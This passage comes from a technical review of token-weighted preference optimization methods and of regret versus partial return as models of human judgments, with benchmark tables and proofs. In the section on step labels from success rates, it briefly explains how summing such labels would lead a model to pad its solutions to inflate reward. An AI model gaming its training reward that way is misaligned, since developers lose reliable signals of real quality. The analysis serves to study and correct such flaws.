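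Nguyen and colleagues say that TBPO doesn't simply copy the label to every position, because the comparisons depend on the prefixes and the correction stops a single token from accounting for the whole difference. But the same label still determines the winner of every comparison, and an error in the longer response that comes after the shorter one has ended isn't compared with anything.

### Weights from a judge's attention

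Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, propose AttentionPO, which assumes that the important tokens are the ones a judge attends to. They prompt the reference model to compare the two responses, without giving it the preference label, and to answer with a single token. Each response token's weight is the attention it receives from that answer token, averaged over both orders of presentation and rescaled so that the weights within a response average 1.

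The weights are very uneven. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the largest weight in a chosen response is typically about 33 times the average. Tokens such as "Yes", "No" and "(Note" are among the most heavily weighted.

AttentionPO keeps the assumption that people compare whole responses but changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the best policy is approximate, and they prove a bound on its distance from the true one. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between a weight and 1, and $C$ the largest log ratio for any token. For responses averaging 350 tokens, the bound is informative only if $\delta C$ is below about 0.0007. AttentionPO's weights are too uneven to meet that condition, so the bound is almost uninformative.

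### Leaving out common tokens

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use a much simpler rule. They count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give a weight of 0 to any token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the text. The rule masks about 50 types, which together make up 36% to 41% of the text, depending on the tokenizer. Most are words like "the", punctuation and formatting marks. The masked tokens stay in the prefix, so the model still receives them as input. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels wouldn't change the mask.

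The method assumes that common tokens have little to do with people's preferences. Saini and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses that people had judged, using PairRM, a model that ranks responses. PairRM's rankings matched people's judgments 67.8% of the time on full responses and 51.7% on the common tokens alone, where guessing would give 50%. With the common tokens removed, the rankings matched 61.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% when the same number of tokens was removed at random.

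The assumption will sometimes fail. For example, the asterisks that make text bold are masked even if people prefer less bold text. The masked tokens listed in the paper's appendix for Llama 3's tokenizer also include the digits 1 to 4, which can determine whether a calculation is right.

Masking also affects the remaining tokens. If they contribute 0.5 to the margin and the masked tokens contribute 1, masking raises the shared factor from $0.18\beta$ to $0.38\beta$. It also changes the target, because the remaining tokens must account for the whole preference. In the two-token language, no policy would fit all the choices if the opening token were masked.

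### Sparing useful tokens in rejected responses

GAW-PO changes only the weights of rejected tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues assume that a rejected response loses because of some of its tokens, while others would be useful in a good response. To find the useful ones, they compute the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely. They take its dot product with the gradient for the chosen response, and with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is $s_t$, and the weight is

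$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j|s_j|}\right).$$

A positive $s_t$ means that penalizing the token would also make good responses less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. In one answer classifying chemical compounds, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token, including the ones that caused the response to lose. The average weight is 0.489.

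Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss no longer corresponds exactly to DPO's objective. One consequence appears when two responses are equally good, so each wins half the time. DPO's loss is lowest when their implicit rewards are equal, whatever their shared value. If rejected tokens have half the weight, the margin is half of that value, whichever response wins. Training can then lower the loss by making both responses more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning on the dataset would.

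### The reported gains

The table compares each newer method with DPO, using results from the method's own paper. TBPO's figures are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and GAW-PO's are over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length, except TGDPO's.

| Method | Model | Measure | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
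| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| TGDPO | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| TBPO-Q | Mistral 7B | Six benchmarks | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| TBPO-Q | Llama 3 8B | Six benchmarks | 66.2 | 70.4 |
| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | Arena-Hard | 38.5 | 49.7 |
| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
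| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 54.0 | 52.1 |
| Frequent-token mask | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| Frequent-token mask | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| GAW-PO | Olmo 3 7B | 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 42.0 |

AttentionPO's results depend heavily on the test. It gained 11 points on Arena-Hard with one model and lost 2 with the other, but the pattern was reversed on AlpacaEval 2.

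GAW-PO's results also varied widely by benchmark. Its average gain over DPO was 0.97 points, but it gained 4.4 points on the reasoning benchmark BBH and lost 3.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison used a learning rate five times as high for GAW-PO as for DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the same rate, the methods behaved similarly at larger values of $\beta$, so some of the average gain may come from the higher learning rate.

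TBPO differs from DPO in both the shape of its loss and its use of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an earlier method that applies the same family of losses to whole responses. Its average score was about a point below DPO's on Mistral and half a point below on Llama, so the shape of the loss alone doesn't explain TBPO's gain. Averaging over positions, which reduces the influence of length, might explain part of it.

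### Better credit or steadier training?

TGDPO's experiments suggest that the quality of the token credits has a limited effect. Zhu and colleagues took credits from two DPO models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%. The resulting TGDPO models reached 42.8% and 43.9%, respectively, and both scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard. However, the two DPO models differed only in $\beta$, so their credits may have ranked tokens in much the same way, and the study had no control with shuffled credits. Choosing a better $\beta$ raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 6.9 points, about three times the 2.2 points that TGDPO added to the better DPO model.

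The methods differed more clearly in stability. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate dropped to 30.7%, about where the model had started. TGDPO's remained at 43.9%.

The frequent-token mask is harder to interpret. It can raise scores without using the labels, which suggests that removing shared text helps training. Saini and colleagues also found that the gradients of chosen and rejected responses were less similar after masking. But the benefit depends on how many token types are masked. On Llama 3, masking about 50 gave a win rate of 53.1%, but masking 25 gave 48.2% and masking 100 gave 42.7%, both below DPO's 50.4%. If common tokens only added noise, masking 25 types should have helped a little.

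A random mask of 50 types scored 50.2%, but that is a weak control because most token types are rare, so the mask covers little text. In a separate count, Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random types on average to cover as much text as 52 frequent ones, but they didn't train a model with such a mask. *ConfPO* (2025), which trains only on tokens chosen by the model's confidence, also reports that random selection doesn't help. It reports that its own selection raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.6 to 5.2 points.

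GAW-PO has the most informative controls. At $\beta=0.002$, where DPO lost almost all of its performance, Dutulescu and colleagues compared three ways of weighting rejected tokens:

| Weights for rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Giving every rejected token the same reduced weight was enough to prevent the collapse, so most of the recovery did not depend on identifying particular tokens. GAW-PO's weights added another 2.1 points, but that lead shrinks to about 1 point without HumanEval+. Scores on HumanEval+ varied widely between versions of GAW-PO. The version that grouped the chosen gradients into two clusters scored 63.0, while those with four and eight clusters scored about 75.6.

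The random weights varied more than GAW-PO's, which stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so they were a harsher test than necessary. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would have isolated the effect of their placement.

### Comparisons by rival teams

Several of these papers reran older methods as baselines, including TIS-DPO and *SparsePO* (2024). TIS-DPO gets its weights from two models trained or prompted to have opposite preferences. *SparsePO* learns a mask during training or derives it from the reference model's activations.

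| Method | Rerun by | Model and measure | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, six benchmarks | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| TDPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six benchmarks | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| TDPO | Saini and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| TDPO | Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0 | 37.7 |
| TIS-DPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, six benchmarks | 59.3 | 59.7 |
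| TIS-DPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six benchmarks | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| SparsePO | Saini and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| TGDPO | Saini and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

TDPO shows no consistent advantage over DPO, and it often trails DPO in the experiments for RePO, another later method. In its worst result there, TDPO barely improved on the starting model's 33.6%. Poor settings may be the reason, because Huang and colleagues ran DPO with settings that earlier researchers had tuned but did not do so for TDPO.

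These teams were all promoting their own methods, so the small gains they reported for TIS-DPO, SparsePO and TGDPO are more credible than gains of the same size in the papers that introduced those methods. TGDPO's result is also less certain because Saini and colleagues describe their version as adding a KL penalty at each token, which is not part of the loss that Zhu and colleagues published.

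## What changes when people judge unfinished responses or single turns of a conversation?

The training methods covered so far mostly learn from finished responses to one prompt. For these responses, partial return (the summed reward) and regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones) predict the same choices. Their predictions can differ for unfinished responses and single turns of a conversation, so it matters whether annotators judge a turn by what it achieves by itself or by where it leads. Experiments with conversations favor training on where a turn leads, but they relied mainly on AI judges, so they don't show how far ahead human annotators look.

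### Which condition fails

Partial return and regret agree if both responses start from the same state, chance plays no part after the model's decisions, and no reward can follow the end. Other kinds of comparison break at least one of these conditions:

| What people compare | What breaks the agreement |
|---|---|
| Two unfinished responses to one prompt | More reward can follow |
| Two possible turns in the middle of a conversation | More reward can follow, and it depends on an unpredictable person |
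| Two complete conversations with the same opening | The person's replies add chance |
| Two complete runs of a model that uses tools | Search results, errors and other tool outputs add chance |

When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues add a correction for luck to the formula for regret:

$$\mathrm{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)+\sum_t \ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-Q^*(s_t,a_t).$$

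The term $\ell_t$ is positive when an action's outcome is better than expected for that action. Adding it back removes the effect of luck from the regret, a correction that partial return lacks.

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program without saying what is wrong with it. If the model guesses, it earns 1 point and the conversation ends. If it asks a clarifying question, it earns nothing yet. Three in four users reply, and the model can then earn 4 points. The rest leave, and it gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 3 points on average, so asking has a regret of 0 and guessing has a regret of 2.

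An annotator who sees only the two possible turns will choose the guess about 73% of the time if they judge by partial return, and the question about 88% of the time if they judge by regret. Seeing the complete conversations doesn't remove the disagreement. An annotator judging by partial return still chooses the guess 73% of the time if the user left, but chooses the question 95% of the time if the user stayed. One judging by regret chooses the question 88% of the time in both cases, because the model didn't decide whether the user stayed.

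### Each turn as a separate task

Standard RLHF treats the conversation so far as the prompt and the next reply as a single action. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1 within a reply, but between turns it is effectively 0, because nothing that happens after a reply changes its score.

Knox and colleagues object that developers of conversational systems such as ChatGPT never explain their choice of discount factor. A reward function normally scores a task by adding up rewards from beginning to end, and changing the discount factor often changes which policy is best. The preference labels can't be used to choose the factor either, because each comparison covers a single turn. With no later reward to discount, training learns the same reward function whatever the factor is.

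The effect of the discount factor $\gamma$ is visible in the formula for the value of a turn:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

With $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward counts. In the programming example, the model would guess, because guessing earns 1 point now instead of 0, and it would lose 2 points on average.

If annotators judge by regret, however, the learned scores estimate optimal advantages, which are 0 for the best available turn. When these scores are used as rewards, the highest possible return from any later state is 0, so $\gamma$ multiplies 0 and has no effect. Picking the highest-scoring turn is therefore right whatever the value of $\gamma$. In the example, the question scores 0 and the guess scores −2, so the model asks the question.

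This argument applies to whole turns, not individual tokens. The person reacts only when the turn is complete. Knox and colleagues regard token-by-token generation as a practical way to search an enormous set of possible turns, and they take no position on whether to treat that search as its own reinforcement learning problem.

The argument justifies standard training only if annotators judge turns by their optimal advantage. To judge the clarifying question this way, they would have to estimate how often users reply and how much a good model could do with the answer. Knox and colleagues base their case for regret on people's choices in a driving game, which required much less foresight.

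Annotators may instead reward immediate appeal, which would make standard training short-sighted. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) start from this view in *CollabLLM*, arguing that RLHF mainly rewards the immediate reply, so models tend to answer directly even when asking for more context would help the user more. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can hardly know whether to prefer an answer or a question without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does next. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake even when it is part of a good strategy.

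Training on the outcomes of whole conversations should bring little improvement if labels for single turns are accurate optimal advantages, but it should help if those labels reflect immediate appeal.

### Does it help to look past the current turn?

Lang and colleagues tested this with one language model playing a teacher and another playing a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, following a written description of good teaching. For single-turn training, it compared two possible teacher turns by their effect on the overall conversation, which is close to comparing their advantages. For multi-turn training, it compared two complete conversations.

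Training on whole conversations worked better than training on single turns. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the teacher trained by multi-turn RLHF beat the one trained by single-turn RLHF 54.8% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters, and 82.0% of the time when they had 3 billion. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5, the multi-turn teacher won 60.1% of the time. Flan-T5's judgments weren't entirely consistent, though, since the single-turn teacher beat the fine-tuned starting model 83.6% of the time, while the multi-turn teacher beat it 78.8% of the time.

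Another baseline shows that the judge's lack of foresight may not have been the main problem. The researchers continued the conversation to its end from each of the two possible turns and had the judge compare the results. A teacher trained on these labels did no better than one trained on the judge's predictions: it won 48.5% of their direct comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the teacher changes during training. The labels also compare only turns that follow the same history, so they don't show how one line of conversation compares with a different one.

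Playing a conversation out also measures a turn's advantage when the current model writes the continuation, which can differ from the optimal advantage. In the programming example, suppose the model uses the user's reply poorly and earns only 1 point instead of 4. Asking is then worth 0.75 points on average, less than guessing, even though a better model would ask.

The best results came from Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and trains the teacher against its own conversations. One version beat single-turn RLHF 72.3% of the time at the smaller size and 95.1% at the larger. Since the training method changed too, this advantage may not come entirely from comparing whole conversations. In a car-selling task, such comparisons gave MTPO enough information to match reinforcement learning on the price itself. MTPO reached an average price of 58.6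 in the benchmark's units, compared with 58.4 for reinforcement learning.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a method that generates two conversations with the same beginning but a different turn at one point, continues both to the end, and scores each as a whole, so it needs no turn-level labels. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values of the two diverging turns, provided the current model writes all later turns. In the programming example with a capable model, the conversation with the question beats the one with the guess by 3 points three quarters of the time and loses by 1 point otherwise. The average difference is 2 points, which matches the difference between the two turns' Q-values, 3 and 1.

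REFUEL then adjusts the model $\pi$ so that, for two possible turns $y$ and $y'$ after a history $s$,

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx R-R',$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two finished conversations and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The left side is a difference between implicit rewards, as in DPO, with whole turns as actions and the model's previous version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference.

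Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. They varied whether the history came from a dataset or from the model's own conversations, and whether training covered only the last turn or any turn. All four versions use the same kind of loss. The table gives win rates in percent against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

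| History | Trained turn | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Last | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Any (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change added about 2.5 points to the average win rate, a modest gain given that a win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. The gains came late in the conversation, while results on the first turn got worse. At turn 5, the trained model had a higher win rate than the much larger model that played the user (58.6% against 55.4%).

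Nothing follows the last turn, so partial return and regret lead to the same judgment of it, and training on it isn't the same as rewarding immediate appeal. The comparison therefore shows that training earlier turns on their consequences helps, but it doesn't show how an annotator would judge those turns.

Some of REFUEL's benefit also doesn't come from influencing the user. In another experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the model answered. On the UltraInteract dataset, REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons, compared with 73.4% for last-turn training on the model's own histories. But training any turn on histories from the dataset reduced the win rate to 34.4%. Looking ahead can evidently fail badly when the training conversations differ from the ones the model will have.

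Wu and colleagues tested immediate appeal more directly. They score a turn $m$ after a history $h$ by the expected quality of the conversation that follows:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation})\mid h,m\big].$$

The conversation's quality, $R^*$, combines task success with a language model's rating of how interactive the exchange was, and subtracts a penalty for length. A language model plays the user for up to $w$ further turns to estimate the expectation. With $w=0$, the score depends only on the immediate reply.

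On a document-editing task, Wu and colleagues compared a reward that doesn't look ahead ($w=0$) with rewards that do ($w=1$ to $3$). Looking ahead produced documents closer to the target text, used fewer tokens and made conversations more interactive, and looking further ahead generally helped more. This is good evidence that rewarding immediate appeal trains a worse partner than a forward-looking reward of the same kind, but not that human annotators reward immediate appeal.

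In their main results, Wu and colleagues compare the trained model with the same Llama model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy in mathematics conversations rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. The interactivity rating in document editing rose from 62 to 92, but training had rewarded that rating directly. They also asked 201 people, none of whom had labeled the training data, to write documents with an AI assistant. With the multi-turn model, people were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

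These gains would be hard to explain if turn-level labels were accurate optimal advantages. But none of the three studies trained on human choices between single turns, so human annotators might look further ahead than Gemini did. It would also be hard to distinguish an annotator who ignores later turns from one who predicts them wrongly, since either could prefer a hasty answer to a useful question.

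### Why a step's success rate is not its reward

Rewards and values are also easy to confuse when developers label the separate steps of a single response. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularized a way to label steps without human annotators. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers becomes that step's label. These labels correlated strongly with human annotations.

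This share estimates the value of the prefix that ends with the step:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=P(\text{correct final answer}\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the model that finishes the solutions. If a checker grades only the final answer, every earlier step has a reward of 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same kind of estimate correctly in VinePPO, where a step's credit was the change in the success rate.

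When training adds up the labels, it matters whether each step is labeled with the success rate after it or with the change in that rate. Suppose the success rate is 50% at the problem statement, 75% after a good first step, and 100% after the second step and again after the final answer. If the success rates are the rewards, they add up to 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 2.75. If the model restates the first step twice, the total rises to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 4.25, so the model would learn to pad its solutions. The changes in the success rate add up to 0.5 for both solutions, because restating a step doesn't change the rate.

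The labels also depend on the model that finishes the solutions. A correct step can get a low label because the rest of the problem is hard, and a mistake can get a high one because the model usually corrects it. Kim and colleagues criticize treating these labels as local rewards because they depend on how the reasoning is likely to continue.

Labels for the steps of an unfinished solution don't measure ordinary regret, because regret assumes the best possible continuation. If only the final answer counts, a writer with enough room left can admit a mistake and start again. The optimal value of almost every unfinished solution is therefore 1, and a wrong step has zero regret unless too little room remains to fix it. To find the mistake, we need the value for a writer who might fail to correct it.

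### Regret relative to the writer

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, build such a writer into the definition of regret. With $\mu$ for the policy that produced the behavior, they define

$$\mathrm{regret}(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Contrastive Preference Learning uses $Q^*$ in place of $Q^{\mu}$, so it judges every action as if the best possible behavior would follow.

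Cho and colleagues argue that assuming all the data reflect optimal behavior can mislead a learner when the data come from several policies. In their example, a strong policy gets its best result after reaching one state and a weak policy after reaching another, so the resulting preferences seem to contradict each other. Under this assumption, the learner has to attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment, and may learn to seek the wrong state. Labeling each segment with the policy that produced it removes the confusion.

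To train on this regret without learning a reward function, they prove that

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\mu}(s,a)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_l$ is the state $l$ steps later and $\alpha$ is the weight of a bonus for randomness. The cost of the writer's future mistakes is thus a discounted sum of its divergences from the best policy. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely and pulls the model toward the policy that produced it, while pushing the model away from the other segment's policy. In practice, the method treats the rest of each recorded segment as a single sample of the future. Without any look-ahead, it becomes Contrastive Preference Learning.

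Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. With data from one source, its average success rate was 68%, compared with 51% for Contrastive Preference Learning and 63% for a method that first learned a reward function. After they mixed in data from weaker policies, the rates were 57%, 34% and 52%, respectively. The gap between the method and Contrastive Preference Learning widened, as the theory predicts. But a trained critic had generated the labels from estimated regret, which gave an advantage to methods that assume people judge that way.

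Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about chance doesn't apply to ordinary text. They instead justify their language-model version, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), by citing psychological research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened.

### RePO's score

Because RePO's regret depends on how the model that wrote a response would have continued it, it doesn't reduce to return even for complete responses. Identical texts can also have different regrets, which Kim and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a strong and a weak model write the same correct solution, and the solution has only one unfinished prefix after the prompt. From that prefix, the strong model would succeed 90% of the time and the weak one 20%. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the reference model, the regrets are 0.1 for the strong model's text and 0.8 for the weak model's. An annotator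 who doesn't know which model wrote which text couldn't make that distinction.

Computing the regret exactly would require new continuations from every prefix. RePO avoids this by treating the rest of the response as one sample of how the writer continues. For a response of $T$ tokens, its score (the negated regret) is

$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}{\mu(y_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}\right],$$

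without the second term at the last token. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The first term alone gives DPO's score. The second compares the model being trained with the writer on all the tokens still to come.

Collecting the terms for each token shows that RePO also works as a weighted version of DPO. Token $j$ appears once in the first term and again in the second term of every earlier token, so the weight on its log probability is

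$$1+\sum_{t=1}^{j-1}\frac{1}{T-t}.$$

When RePO trains on a 100-token response, it gives the first token a weight of 1, a token in the middle about 1.7 and the last token about 6.2. This emphasis on the end of the response might partly explain RePO's results, whether or not people judge by regret.

When the writer's probabilities are unavailable, a variant called RePO_det omits $\mu$ from the formula. Because $\mu$ is fixed during training, omitting it doesn't change the tokens' relative weights. It changes only how strongly the pair as a whole affects training, which may explain why the two versions perform so similarly.

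### RePO's results

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For chat, they used about 16,000 pairs of responses from four Qwen models, scored by GPT-5-mini. For mathematics, they used more than 60,000 pairs, each with one solution that a checker accepted and one that it rejected. The training pairs included no human choices, so better results can't show that people judge by regret.

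One of the baselines, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses a separate good-or-bad label for each response. It has the same implicit rewards as DPO and no regret term. The table gives win rates on the chat benchmarks (adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2) and accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, all in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
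| 1.7B | Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| 4B | Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| 1.7B | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 1.7B | MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| 4B | GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| 4B | MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beat DPO in every row of the results, but KTO often matched or beat RePO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO beat RePO on all five mathematics benchmarks, both in the main results and in averages over five random seeds, so large gains over DPO evidently don't require a regret term.

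The mathematics comparison also favored RePO because Kim and colleagues tuned the settings only for its two versions, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the baselines. In the chat experiments, they tuned every method and chose the same learning rate for all, so RePO's advantage over DPO there is more convincing.

RePO_det also did well with Llama models trained on the Qwen solutions. It raised an 8-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 20.0% to 62.2%, while DPO reached 44.5% and KTO 61.6%. It raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on MATH from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 82.0% to 80.4%.

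### Solutions with the end cut off

Kim and colleagues included unfinished text in one experiment. They removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labeled each shortened solution as worse than the original. They then added about 30,000 of these pairs to the training data.

With the extra pairs, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% for the larger one. RePO's barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3% for the smaller model and from 90.6% to 91.0% for the larger. DPO's token scores also moved closer to RePO's. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions, which DPO must learn from examples.

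Such a preference is plausible because RePO puts its largest weights on the final tokens, but the experiment allows other explanations. DPO may have benefited from more training, given its low learning rate. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs would have tested this. The DPO baseline also varied between experiments. With DPO, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on MATH in the main results and 63.7% in this experiment before the extra pairs were added. With RePO it scored 65.5% in both, so RePO's lead was about 9 points in the main results and about 2 points here.

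The labels don't favor regret over partial return. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the finished solution has a partial return of 1 and the shortened one has 0, so partial return predicts that the finished solution will win about 73% of the time. Ordinary regret predicts a tie, because the best possible writer could still complete the shortened solution. Kim and colleagues support the labels with a proof that, under certain assumptions, a correct final step has no more regret than an average earlier step. But RePO's score adds up the regret of all the steps, so the proof doesn't establish which text should win. The researchers also assigned these labels by rule, without asking anyone to compare finished and unfinished solutions.

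## How much harm does the wrong preference model do?

Mistaking regret for partial return does almost no harm when a language model learns from comparisons of whole responses, because both predict the same choices there. The mistake can matter when training adds up scores learned from shorter pieces of behavior, because a small constant error in each score then favors longer or shorter episodes. DPO makes a different assumption, that the model can express people's preferences. When it can't, training can go badly even with unlimited data.

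### Optimal advantages as rewards

A developer who mistakes exact optimal advantages for rewards still gets the same optimal policies. Knox and colleagues derive this from their more general Theorem 3.1. Under that theorem, when the highest available reward in every state is 0, a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an action with the highest immediate reward.

The proof is short. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0 either. Every state offers an action with a reward of 0, so a policy that always picks such an action gets a return of exactly 0. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, and

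$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]=r(s,a).$$

Optimal advantages meet the condition because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0. The best policies for the original reward also pick the action with the highest advantage, so the two sets of best policies are the same (Corollary 3.1).

Advantages can even be easier to learn from than the true reward, because they immediately show which action is best. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 grid worlds, using advantages estimated from 100,000 noise-free synthetic preferences. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, improved faster with these estimates than with the true reward. In the published version, however, they report that picking the action with the highest estimated advantage did better than every variant that used reinforcement learning.

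### Advantages of an ordinary policy

Developers rarely know the best way to finish a response, so they can't compute optimal advantages. They can estimate the advantages of an ordinary policy $\mu$ by sampling continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did in VinePPO. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy are valid step rewards.

For text, the reason is the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping:

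$$\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+V^{\mu}(s_{t+1})-V^{\mu}(s_t)\big]=R(y)-V^{\mu}(x).$$

Every response to a prompt loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change. When transitions are random, the equation holds on average.

Unlike optimal advantages, the advantages of an ordinary policy don't always show which action is best. For the coin-tossing writer of the two-token language, both openings have an advantage of 0, so picking the highest immediate advantage doesn't favor a as the opening. Reinforcement learning does favor a, because it maximizes the total advantage, which is highest for aa.

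Theorem 6 covers estimated advantages. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimates on some distribution $\nu$ of states and actions. Suppose training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose return under the estimated rewards is within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best possible. Then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 2H\sqrt{C(\nu)}\;\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected true return, $H$ is the number of steps, and $C(\nu)$ measures how well $\nu$ covers the decisions that any policy might make. With 10 steps, $C(\nu)=4$ and an error of 0.01, the first term is 0.4, which is large when returns lie between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that advantages are the right target, but $C(\nu)$ can be enormous for long texts, so the theorem guarantees little when advantages are estimated roughly.

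### Q-values as rewards

The same guarantee fails for Q-values. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step task. The first step earns nothing and leads either left or right. On the left, the second step can earn 1 or 0. On the right, it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go left and earn 1.

Under a policy $\mu$ that makes the worse choice at the second step on either side, going left has a Q-value of 0 and going right has a Q-value of 1/2. At the second step, each Q-value equals the reward. The table adds up each kind of step reward for the better choice on each side.

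| First step | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

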